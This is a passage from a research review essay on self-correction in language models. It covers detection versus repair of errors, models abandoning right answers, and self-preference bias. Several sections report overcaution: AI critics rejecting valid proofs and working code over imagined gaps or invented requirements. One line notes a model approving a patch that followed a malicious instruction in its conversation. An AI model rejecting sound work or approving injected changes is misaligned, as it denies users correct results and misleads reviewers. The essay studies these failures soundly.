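Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. Their method differs somewhat from critique, because the model never read its mistaken step or an explanation of the error, and the software made sure that it wrote something else. Even with the exact location of the mistake, 56% to 82% of wrong answers stayed wrong.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) tested five models on mathematics and science questions in 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method. In six combinations, a model reviewed its own answer, and in the other eight, three copies of a model debated for five rounds. A program counted every changed answer as a detection. Most changed answers were wrong in every combination, with the share ranging from 53% to 94% overall and from 65% to 89% for self-correction alone.

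The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Tyen and colleagues find more repairs than losses, while Nilayam and colleagues find more wrong revisions than right ones. These findings can both be true, because a revision that replaces one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. For the same reason, extra rounds can improve accuracy even when most revisions end wrong, though Nilayam and colleagues argue otherwise. In their own debates on AIME, a mathematics contest, 84% of GPT-4.1's revisions ended wrong, yet accuracy rose by 8.5 points. They attribute the rise to voting among the copies, but it still shows that the share of wrong revisions doesn't by itself determine whether accuracy improves.

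*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* measured detection and correction with separate prompts. GPT-3.5 detected 137 of its 168 wrong answers to arithmetic problems but corrected only 45. When the models had to name the faulty step themselves and then use it as a hint, GPT-3.5's corrections fell from 45 to 26, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 43 to 19 out of 148. The paper reports that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30. With so few errors, chance could easily explain both that rise and the low correction rate without hints (5 in 30, 95% confidence interval 6% to 35%). The usefulness of a model's own hint depends on how well the model can find the mistake, so the results for GPT-3.5 and Claude are compatible with Tyen and colleagues' finding that models correct more mistakes when given the true location.

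The paper attributes DeepSeek's low correction rate to the kind of errors it makes. Its hypothesis is that stronger models make fewer calculation errors and more mistakes in setting up the problem, which are harder to notice on rereading. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. However, each model classified its own errors, and a model that can't locate a mistake may not classify it well either.

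None of this explains why a model starts to doubt a right answer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tested only wrong answers, so it couldn't measure how often models abandon right ones. When the first answer is right, the model has no better answer to find, so any real change makes it wrong, though some revisers ignore the objection and keep the answer. Poor correction matters indirectly, because it leaves fewer repaired answers to offset the right ones lost.

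### Whether flips are rare

Nilayam and colleagues say that a model changed a right answer in fewer than 2% of revisions, which conflicts with nearly every other study. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, for instance, GPT-4o flipped its answer in about two thirds of its revisions on BoolQ.

The claim that almost every revision started from a wrong answer also conflicts with the paper's own results, because self-correction could then hardly lower accuracy. It lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by two points on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and that of the small Llama-3.2-1B by ten points on GSM8K.

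The GPQA figures allow a rough count of the right answers that GPT-4.1 gave up. The model answered each question three times, which makes 594 pairs of first and second answers. It changed its answer in 126 pairs, and 43 of the new answers were right. Each answer is a single letter, so those 43 must have replaced wrong answers. Accuracy still fell by 12 answers overall, so about 55 right answers were lost. The reported revision rate implies that the program set aside 12 pairs as unreadable. Even if all 12 were right answers followed by unreadable ones, at least 43 of the 55 were changed from right to wrong, or about a third of the revisions.

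Those 43 flips are 11% of the 395 answers that GPT-4.1 first got right, close to the 11.3% that Zhang and colleagues found for GPT-4o on easier questions. On this evidence, the newer model isn't unusually likely to keep a right answer. Gentle prompts don't explain the low figure either, because the self-correction procedure follows the one in which Huang and colleagues found large losses.

Differing definitions explain part of the confusion. Zhang and colleagues divide flips by the number of right answers, while Nilayam and colleagues divide flips by the number of revisions and then count them as miscorrections. Their headline range of 53% to 94% therefore combines harmful flips with harmless changes from one wrong answer to another. Nearly nine in ten of the revisions also come from debates, where an agent with a right answer may see others agree with it. A figure pooled over all revisions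 could therefore stay low even if self-correction did a lot of damage.

Nilayam and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a model changed a right answer to a wrong one. Two people labelled the apparent cause of each change and agreed on 72% of the cases. They disagreed mainly about whether the model had doubted a right answer or had redone the calculation and made a mistake.

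## When models reject their own good answers

A critic can reject a right answer without affecting the final score, because the reviser may ignore the objection. The experiments with "Are you sure?" count flips, so they miss some of the right answers that a model's own criticism rejects. But a system that discards whatever the critic rejects would lose those answers.

### One generator, three critics

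*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) recorded what happened after every rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, attempted 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Tanveer sent the same 100 solutions to three critics: Flash-Lite itself, the open model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems. When a critic rejected a solution, Flash-Lite read the critique and revised the solution once. All three critics judged identical solutions, so luck in the first attempts can't explain any difference between the critics.

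| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) | 2 (4%) |
| – repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| – replaced with another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| – left unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected (of 52) | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| – flipped | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| – left unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

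The 12-point gain with gpt-oss is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005). The 6-point gain from self-review could be (p = 0.15), and so could the difference between the two gains (p = 0.24). There is much stronger evidence that Flash-Lite wrongly rejects more answers than gpt-oss does. It rejected 17 correct answers that gpt-oss accepted, and the reverse never happened.

In one of the three flips, the right answer was 17, a count of circles through sets of three points. The critic cited a theorem about triangles to object that the circles might not all be distinct, and the reviser changed the answer to 7. In 15 other cases, the reviser received a similar objection to a right answer and kept the answer. Tanveer calls this "revision inertia" and warns that it can make a bad critic look safe.

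If the reviser had acted on all 18 false rejections, and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have been 52 − 18 + 9 = 43%. It might also have corrected some of the nine wrong answers it left unchanged if it had followed the critic, but correcting all nine would only have returned accuracy to 52%, its level without review.

"Inertia" isn't quite the right word, though. The reviser changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers that the self-critic rejected, but only 3 of the 18 right ones. It was much readier to give way when it was wrong, so it was acting as a second and better filter. (It may simply have solved the problem again and arrived at the same number.)

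Samanta and colleagues deliberately built a safeguard like this. Their loop returned to the first answer if the critic rejected a solution but couldn't identify a faulty step, or if the critic was still rejecting solutions when the loop reached its limit. Without the safeguard, runs broke 51% of answers and fixed 2% in the first case, and broke 77% and fixed 5% in the second. With it, the loop fixed more answers than it broke.

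Whether a harsh critic does harm also depends on what the system does with rejected answers. If Tanveer's system had discarded them instead of revising them, it would have kept 41 answers after self-review, 83% of them right, and 72 after review by gpt-oss, 71% of them right. A harsh critic can be useful to someone who can easily generate more candidates, or who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. It is a poor choice when every question needs an answer and the reviser follows the critic's feedback.

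Tanveer describes the experiment as a pilot, with one generator, one prompt for the critics and one round of revision. The critics saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they may have objected to steps that were merely out of view. The provider's token limit also cut off 16% of gpt-oss's reviews, which Tanveer counted as acceptances. As Tanveer notes, that rule lowers the measured detection rate, but it could also hide false rejections. Only one was recorded for gpt-oss, so a few more would change the comparison. Based on the figures in the table, gpt-oss has a sensitivity (d′) of 2.2 and the self-critic 1.5, but with five false rejections gpt-oss would also have scored 1.5.

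### A right answer among the samples

A model that answers the same question many times can also lose a right answer by choosing a wrong one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) separated coverage, the share of questions for which at least one answer is right, from the ability to pick out that answer.

*The Self-Verification Cliff*, a paper by Jain from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, measured how often models fail to choose a right answer they have already written. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight answers to each of 86 AIME problems and then chose one by its own judgement. At least one answer was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a right one on only 41.9%, so it passed over a right answer on 11 problems. Jain reports that the model achieved 36% of the gain over a single answer that a perfect choice would have given, which implies that a single answer was right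 about 35% of the time. Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of its possible gain.

Majority voting didn't close the gap. A stronger critic from another model family improved the choice by 3.5 points and a weaker one made it worse by 2.3 points, but these are differences of only three and two problems out of 86. Jain also argues that the gap widens as models get better at generating answers, because it was larger in absolute terms for the stronger of the two models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

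This failure resembles Flash-Lite's but isn't caused by overcaution. A model that must choose one of eight answers can't reject them all, however much it doubts them, so the gap reflects poor sensitivity alone. In *Large Language Monkeys*, more than 90% of the graded solutions with right answers followed valid reasoning, including those to problems that the model rarely solved, so the right answers aren't just lucky guesses that no critic could recognise.

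### Working code and valid proofs

Critics also reject good work by others. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program, and asked whether each program met its requirement. The models couldn't run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows results for three of the models on HumanEval, giving the share of correct programs they rejected, then the share of buggy programs they accepted.

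| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0.0% | 73.2% / 0.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

Asking GPT-4o for more than a verdict nearly tripled its false rejections, although the prompts asked for the verdict first. It already accepted hardly any buggy programs, so the extra strictness had almost no benefit. For Claude, the longer prompts mainly changed the threshold for rejecting a program, since its sensitivity was similar under the shortest prompt (2.6) and the longest (2.9). Mistral Small instead rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain its verdict (31.1%, down from 35.9%).

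The models' explanations for 4,190 false rejections suggest that their objections went beyond style. In 48% of them, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. Some objections may still be fair, because a short task description can leave details open. Jin and Chen propose checking the model's claim by running both the original program and the model's proposed fix against tests.

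Whether a mathematical proof is complete is even more open to dispute. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had critics judge 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level that mathematicians had already marked as valid or invalid. The sensitivities below are calculated from the two rates.

| Critic | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
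|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high reasoning effort) | 73.3% | 21.1% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 4.8% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 1.5 |

GPT-5.5 appears harsher than Claude Opus 4.8 mostly because it applies a stricter threshold for accepting proofs. GPT-5.2 is the exception, with clearly lower sensitivity. Of the 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected, Kong and colleagues attributed 94 to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or an equivalent formulation as a serious error.

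Critics make the same mistake with research-level proofs. The critic in *ProofCouncil* (2026), an agent that works on open mathematical problems, stopped many bad solutions. On one problem, though, it rejected the solution at every stage, and human referees later judged the final version correct apart from minor revisions. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), ordinary GPT-5.4 checkers rejected valid proofs over imagined gaps and standard notation, and also approved proofs with fatal flaws. Making the checkers stricter or more lenient can't fix both errors. An agent that checked each step separately caught the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones.

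Harsh critics may be the minority. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, concludes that those based on language models mostly lean towards acceptance. On one set of mathematics problems, one such verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. The review's main counterexample, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

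### Whether models favour their own text

Well-known research suggests that a model critiquing itself should be too lenient. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each choose the better of two summaries of a news article, one its own and the other by another model or a person. Each pair was shown in both orders. The models favoured their own summaries more than differences in quality could explain, since two models judging the same pairs can't both be right to prefer their own.

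The models could also recognise their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 told its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after training on 500 examples. The better a model recognised its own text, the more it preferred that text. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that recognition causes the preference, but they say the correlation doesn't prove it.

A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore used tasks with checkable answers and looked at cases where the judging model's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. On one set of tasks, 11 judging models still chose their own wrong answer 40% to 68% of the time.

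That looks like bias, but a judge that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognise a right answer to it, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured

excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

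where the alternative in both cases is the same better answer. On reading comprehension, Llama-3.1-8B picked its own wrong answers with an average probability of 33.5%, but the excess was −7.6 points, so it was more attracted to other models' mistakes. Gemma-2-9B, on open-ended questions, went from 43.5% to an excess of 22.9 points, which is still a substantial bias. Across four earlier experimental designs, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

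Other recent work also finds that self-preference is small or uneven. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) used pairs of answers that two outside models had scored as nearly equal. According to Żatuchin's summary in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. Żatuchin also reanalysed an experiment in which five models, all from 2024 or earlier, chose between descriptions written by people and by models. A model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the text's general appeal predicted (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The models shared a preference for text written by any language model, especially GPT-4.

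### Too harsh or too lenient

Self-preference and overcautious self-criticism can coexist. Most studies of self-preference ask a judge to choose between two texts, while Tanveer's critics had to accept or reject a single text. A model could prefer its own solution to every alternative and still reject it for falling short of an absolute standard.

Flash-Lite reviewed only its own solutions, so its 35% false rejection rate doesn't show that it is harsher on itself than on other models. Tanveer contrasts the rate with self-preference and calls it "the opposite sign", but that comparison requires Flash-Lite to judge other models' correct answers too. It might also reject a third of those.

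Experiments that make this comparison mostly find that models are more lenient towards their own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to accept correct mathematical work if it was their own. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, critics favoured their own answers, especially when those answers were wrong. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) gave models program-verified corrections to their own drafts. The models accepted these about as readily as a model that hadn't written the draft, and an early sign of extra self-doubt did not recur in a larger test. When models rejected a good correction, 97% of the reasons they gave were supposed flaws in the correction. Flash-Lite's false rejections are therefore more likely to come from a general tendency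 to find fault than from being harsher on its own work.

That readiness can vary widely within the same model. Llama-3.1-8B rejected none of the 52 correct answers in Tanveer's experiment, but 57% to 87% of the correct HumanEval programs in Jin and Chen's. The two experiments used different tasks and prompts. Tanveer found that even shortening the input changed Llama's responses from mostly empty reviews to fluent approval. The role label and the rest of the critic's context may also affect how readily a model rejects an answer.

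Training also affects how readily a critic rejects answers, and a critic that sees mostly flawed work in training learns to expect it. Kong and colleagues trained a proof critic, at one stage adding difficult examples in which most of the proofs were flawed. On 94 test proofs, its false rejection rate rose from 33.9% to 43.2%, while its sensitivity stayed at about 1.0. They then added about 1,200 valid proofs, made by repairing flawed ones. False rejections fell to 18.6% and sensitivity rose to 1.6. Yang and colleagues' mixed training examples had a similar benefit on BoolQ.

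Among the models that Lu and colleagues tested, better problem-solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong solutions, possibly because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An error that survives those checks is probably one that the model is bad at noticing, so the same model will tend to miss it again on review.

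The same reasoning may explain why Flash-Lite rejected so many correct answers. A critic with no shortcut for checking an answer has to solve the problem again and compare the results. If the model often gets a different answer each time, it will catch most of its errors but also reject many right answers, as Flash-Lite did on problems it solved only half the time. If it makes the same mistake each time, it will approve its own errors. None of these studies tested this directly, but an experimenter could sample the generator repeatedly on each problem and check whether the false rejections fall mainly where its answers vary.

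## Does it matter whose words the model thinks it is checking?

If separate critics help because models are less critical of text marked as their own, a developer could get the same benefit by moving the answer into the user's message and changing nothing else. When researchers tried this with planted errors, it had a large effect on whether models pointed out the error. The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made naturally, and there was no clear effect on final answers.

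### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025, revised 2026), Tsui gave models a question and a wrong answer. In one version, the wrong answer was in the model's own turn, and the model continued writing from there. In the other, the same words followed the question in the user's message, and the model replied in a new turn. In one example, when the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 was in the model's own turn, the model ended the turn without correcting the error. When the same statement came from the user, the model objected and gave the answer as 2.

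Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's turn) / P(right answer | error in the user's turn)

On one set of grade-school problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in its own turn. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or 0.328. A blind spot of 0 means the position of the error made no difference, and 1 means the model never recovered from an error in its own turn. The measure is a ratio, so it can be high even for a model that seldom succeeds in either position. On the hardest problems, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 18.1% of errors in the user's message and 2.0% of those in its own turn, a blind spot of 0.89.

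The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") consists of 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or reversed. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning mistake into solutions to 1,313 grade-school problems. PRM800K-SC contains 448 solutions to harder problems, with real mistakes made by a language model. The table shows how often the 14 open models, none of them reasoning models, reached the right answer on average.

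| Dataset | Error in the model's turn | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%. Models varied widely, even on the trivial questions, where Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%. Since models can correct mistakes in the user's message, Tsui concludes that they have the ability to correct their own but often don't use it.

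The two versions differ in more than authorship. When the finished answer is already in the model's own turn, the model can just stop, but when the answer comes in a new message, the model has to write something. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the role label from the position in the conversation, and claims only an effect of "conversational role". The model also wasn't asked to check the answer in its own turn, although it would be in an ordinary self-correction loop. The blind spot may therefore mostly measure whether a model starts to check at all.

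### One word and some training data

The last column of the table supports that reading. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, even though the error was still in the model's own turn. Adding "But" or "However" also reduced the blind spot, though by less.

Tsui traces the problem to the examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. These mostly show polished answers, so they give the model little training in stopping midway to correct a mistake. In five common sets of such examples, the median number of words like "Wait" or "Hold on" per example was zero. In two sets drawn from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

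To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. The blind spot fell by 76%, even though more than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics. Because the blind spot is measured as a ratio, a small part of the fall came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three datasets. On GSM8K-SC, its accuracy on the user's errors dropped from 65.2% to 55.6%. But its accuracy on errors in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, so most of the improvement was real.

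A further experiment changed the model's internal state without changing the text. Tsui recorded that state at the last word of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's, and averaged the difference. Subtracting a multiple of this average while the model processed an error in its own turn should make the error look more like the user's. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K-SC, the strongest setting raised accuracy from 1.9% to 31.4%, nearly halfway to the 65.2% it achieved on the user's errors. A random change of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. This is good evidence that the model represents whose turn it is and that this representation affects correction. "Wait" hardly moved the internal state in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

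Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. A version of Llama-3.3-70B that DeepSeek trained on 600,000 reasoning traces did slightly better on two datasets when the error was in its own turn. Many current models are trained this way, so the 64.5% average probably overstates the problem for them.

### Errors that models made themselves

Most of the planted errors came from another model or from a simple rule. Tsui also collected errors that three small Qwen and Llama models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors in a user message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

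These problems were harder, and the models may have been unable to catch many of the errors wherever they appeared. When olympiad-level problems were excluded from one of the two sources, its range was 10.5% to 12.5%. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the errors a model could have caught.

These figures may overestimate the label's effect, though. The comparison rate for the model's own turn is zero because Tsui selected only answers that the model had got wrong. Almost any second attempt at such questions will produce some right answers by luck. To show that the label itself helps, an experimenter would have to put the same errors back in the model's own turn, ask for another answer, and check whether the model still corrects more of them when they appear in the user's turn. Silver and colleagues' warning that planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones applies here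 too.

### Repeating a claim under another label

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, added the request to check that Tsui's design lacked. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the block where a model writes its thoughts, and kept the tasks on which the model went on for two turns without objecting. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning and to identify and correct any wrong intermediate result. There were five conditions:

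- The claim appeared only in the model's thoughts.
- A user's message repeated the claim.
- A user's message repeated it after the word "Wait".
- A calculator tool returned it.
- A system message contained it in a block labelled "memory".

The claim and the audit request were identical in every condition, and software confirmed that the claim matched byte for byte. A second language model judged whether the response explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

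The researchers tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 tasks in each. In 10 of the 12, at least one of the new labels produced a statistically significant increase in explicit flagging, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine combinations remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Llama-3.3-70B flagged none of the planted claims in logic puzzles when they appeared only in its thoughts, and 93% when a user's message repeated them. GPT-4o went from 40% to 90% on mathematics. As in Tsui's results, some reasoning models had little room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 flagged every claim under every label, although Qwen3-30B still gained 30 points from the memory block.

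The intervention copies the claim rather than moving it, so the repetition alone might draw the model's attention to the claim. As a control, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's thoughts. With Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, this raised flagging from 16.7% to 23.3%, while the memory block raised it to 70.0%.

But other controls with the same model suggest that the role label explains only part of the effect. Marking the claim with brackets, a "NOTE" prefix or a meaningless tag, without changing its role, raised flagging to between 33% and 40%. A system message with a nonsense word in place of "memory" reached 30%, no better than the brackets. Much of the effect therefore came from the word "memory" rather than the system role. An outside source was not always enough either, since Llama-3.3-70B flagged only 3.3% of mathematical claims that seemed to come from a calculator.

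### Naming an error and getting the answer right

Chen and colleagues stress that relabelling makes models point out more errors but doesn't make their final answers more accurate. Models often silently recalculate and reach the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. The table compares error reporting and final-answer accuracy on mathematics.

| Where the claim appears | Qwen2.5-72B: claim flagged | Qwen2.5-72B: final answer right | Llama-3.3-70B: claim flagged | Llama-3.3-70B: final answer right |
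|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts only | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Also in a user's message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Also in a tool result | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Also in a memory block | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

None of the differences in final accuracy was statistically significant. Llama gave the fewest right answers under the label that produced the most flagging, and the most right answers under the label that produced almost none. With only 30 tasks, the experiment can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% interval for Llama's 13-point loss with the memory block runs from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7.

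Whose words the model thinks it is checking matters more when a person or another program reads the criticism, because an error the model names is then far more useful than one it works around without mentioning. If the loop returns only a final answer, most of the apparent gain disappears.

### What relabelling does to right answers

Neither experiment shows whether a new label would stop models from abandoning right answers, because every item in both contains an error. A model that rejected everything in a user's message and solved the problem again would score very well on Tsui's benchmark, even though it would also reject every right answer it was given. Adding "Wait" might also make a model abandon some right answers, as "Are you sure?" does.

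Chen and colleagues came closest with a set of tasks that Qwen2.5-72B had already solved correctly. When they planted a wrong claim in the model's thoughts, the model adopted it in its final answer 83% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% when the same claim came from a user, a tool or the memory block. (The 83% seems to conflict with the table above, where the same model reached the right answer in 77% of cases despite a planted claim in its thoughts. Different prompts may explain the difference.) A model can evidently abandon a correct answer because of an error that looks like its own work, but in self-criticism the model starts with sound work and is asked to doubt it.

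They infer from the low adoption rate that relabelling a correct statement is unlikely to make a model "correct" it, though they note that they did not test this. The inference is weak because a model that tends to reject all outside claims would also adopt very few wrong ones, and would be the most likely to reject a correct one. They call measuring these false corrections "the natural next experiment".

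Such an experiment would use a model's own answers, both right and wrong. Each answer would appear once in the model's turn and once in the user's, with the same surrounding conversation and request to review. The experimenter would record the critic's verdict and the revised answer separately. Comparing the detection and false rejection rates would show whether relabelling made the critic better at telling wrong answers from right ones or only changed how readily it rejected answers. The sample would have to be much larger than 30. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in false rejections from 5% to 10%, an experimenter would need about 430 right answers per condition, or fewer with a paired design.

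Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did part of this with computer code in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and the projects' own tests determined which patches worked. When the patch appeared in a user's message, models rated a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. That figure fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in one response. If the ratings of working and failing patches follow bell curves of equal width, the three figures correspond to sensitivities (d′) of about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7.

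The model rated failing patches higher when they appeared in its own turn, but rated working ones only slightly higher. Moving the patch to a user's message therefore improved the model's judgement rather than just making it harsher. This is the strongest support for the authorship explanation, but the user's message also opened a new context, so the turn label was not the only change. The label alone was also not enough to impair judgement, because the 99% figure did not fall when Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch in the rater's own turn. Telling the model who had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. The loss of judgement seems to require the model's own text in the model's own turn, whereas Tsui found a large effect with other authors' errors. The results may differ because a request for a rating removes the option of not checking.

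Ratings don't show whether a model would change its answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured changes directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B two-choice questions about the latitude of cities, aiming for a difficulty at which about 75% of first answers would be right. A second prompt then gave the model advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with its answer, contradicted it or was blank. This prompt either showed the model's first answer or hid it.

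Gemma changed 13.1% of its answers when they were visible and 32.5% when they were hidden. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed its answer. After contradictory advice, it changed 39% of visible answers and 85% of hidden ones. When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, showing the answer no longer reduced changes, and Gemma changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones.

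This result suggests that a new label may cause flips rather than prevent them. The model was more likely to keep its answers under disagreement when they were presented as its own, and most of those answers were right. Kumaran and colleagues don't report how many of the extra changes were flips and how many were repairs. The model changed its less confident answers more often, so repairs probably made up more than the quarter expected by chance.

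Models may also defer to what a user says. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, studied whether models rely more on their own earlier statements or on the user's. Of the 26 open models they tested, the instruction-trained ones significantly favoured the user's. Putting a wrong answer in a user's message may therefore make a model more critical of it in one setting and more likely to agree with it in another.

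The results from Khullar and Kumaran suggest labeling the answer differently for each role in a system with a separate critic and reviser. The critic may judge an answer more accurately when it appears to come from someone else, while the reviser may be less likely to drop a correct answer that appears to be its own. None of these experiments tested that combination.

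## Does a fresh context help?

When Khullar and colleagues moved a patch into a user's message, they changed both the label on the patch and the conversation around it. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction in the conversation where it had written the patch as in a new context. If the conversation makes the model's judgement worse, a new session alone should improve it.

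Many practitioners assume that a fresh context helps. Course slides from UT Austin recommend sending a coding agent's changes to a new session for review, on the grounds that it has neither worked on the changes nor approved them. But most of the result from the one experiment designed to test this idea disappeared on revision. Other work shows that earlier exchanges affect a critic's verdicts, mainly by making it more or less likely to object.

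### Cross-Context Review and its revision

In *Cross-Context Review* (Tae-Eun Song, March 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. One made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days. The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions.

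The table gives each condition's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the critic's findings that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors the critic finds).

| Session | What the critic sees | F1, first version | F1, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Artifact only | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Same, one review | Whole conversation | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| New, as a subagent | Original request and artifact | 23.8% | 23.8% |
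| Same, second review | Whole conversation and first review | 21.7% | 21.7% |

The first version reported that the new session beat all three alternatives and concluded that "the benefit comes from context separation itself". Its significance tests used only the first of the three runs.

Song later audited the records and excluded one run of the single same-session review. In that run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output. The excluded run must have scored about 20%, because the average of the other two is 27.1%. Without it, the new session's lead over a single same-session review shrank from 4.0 points to 1.5, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version had also said that the ranking held in all three runs, but Song (2026) now reports in *When Does a Second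 Model Help?* that the new session came first only in the first run. The remaining records for these four conditions also contain no raw model output, and Song calls them unverified.

Only the new-session critic's advantage over the second same-session review held up across all three runs (p = 0.004 after correction). The new-session critic listed fewer findings per artifact (4.5 vs. 5.5) but caught more of the planted errors (27.1% vs. 22.7%), so its advantage didn't come only from objecting less.

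The critic in the new session also did not see the original request. The subagent condition partly separates these two changes, because that critic worked in a new session but had the request. It scored 3.3 points lower than the single same-session review, which also had the request. Song did not test that difference, but if the conversation were causing the damage, we would expect the subagent to score higher.

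Language also complicates the comparison, because the critics in new sessions wrote in English and the others in Korean. English may have helped the model reason, but the scoring program compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some correct findings in English.

The experiment also cannot show whether a fresh context protects sound work, because every artifact contained five errors. A finding that matched none of the five counted as false, even if it identified a real flaw that the model had introduced itself.

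### A second round of review

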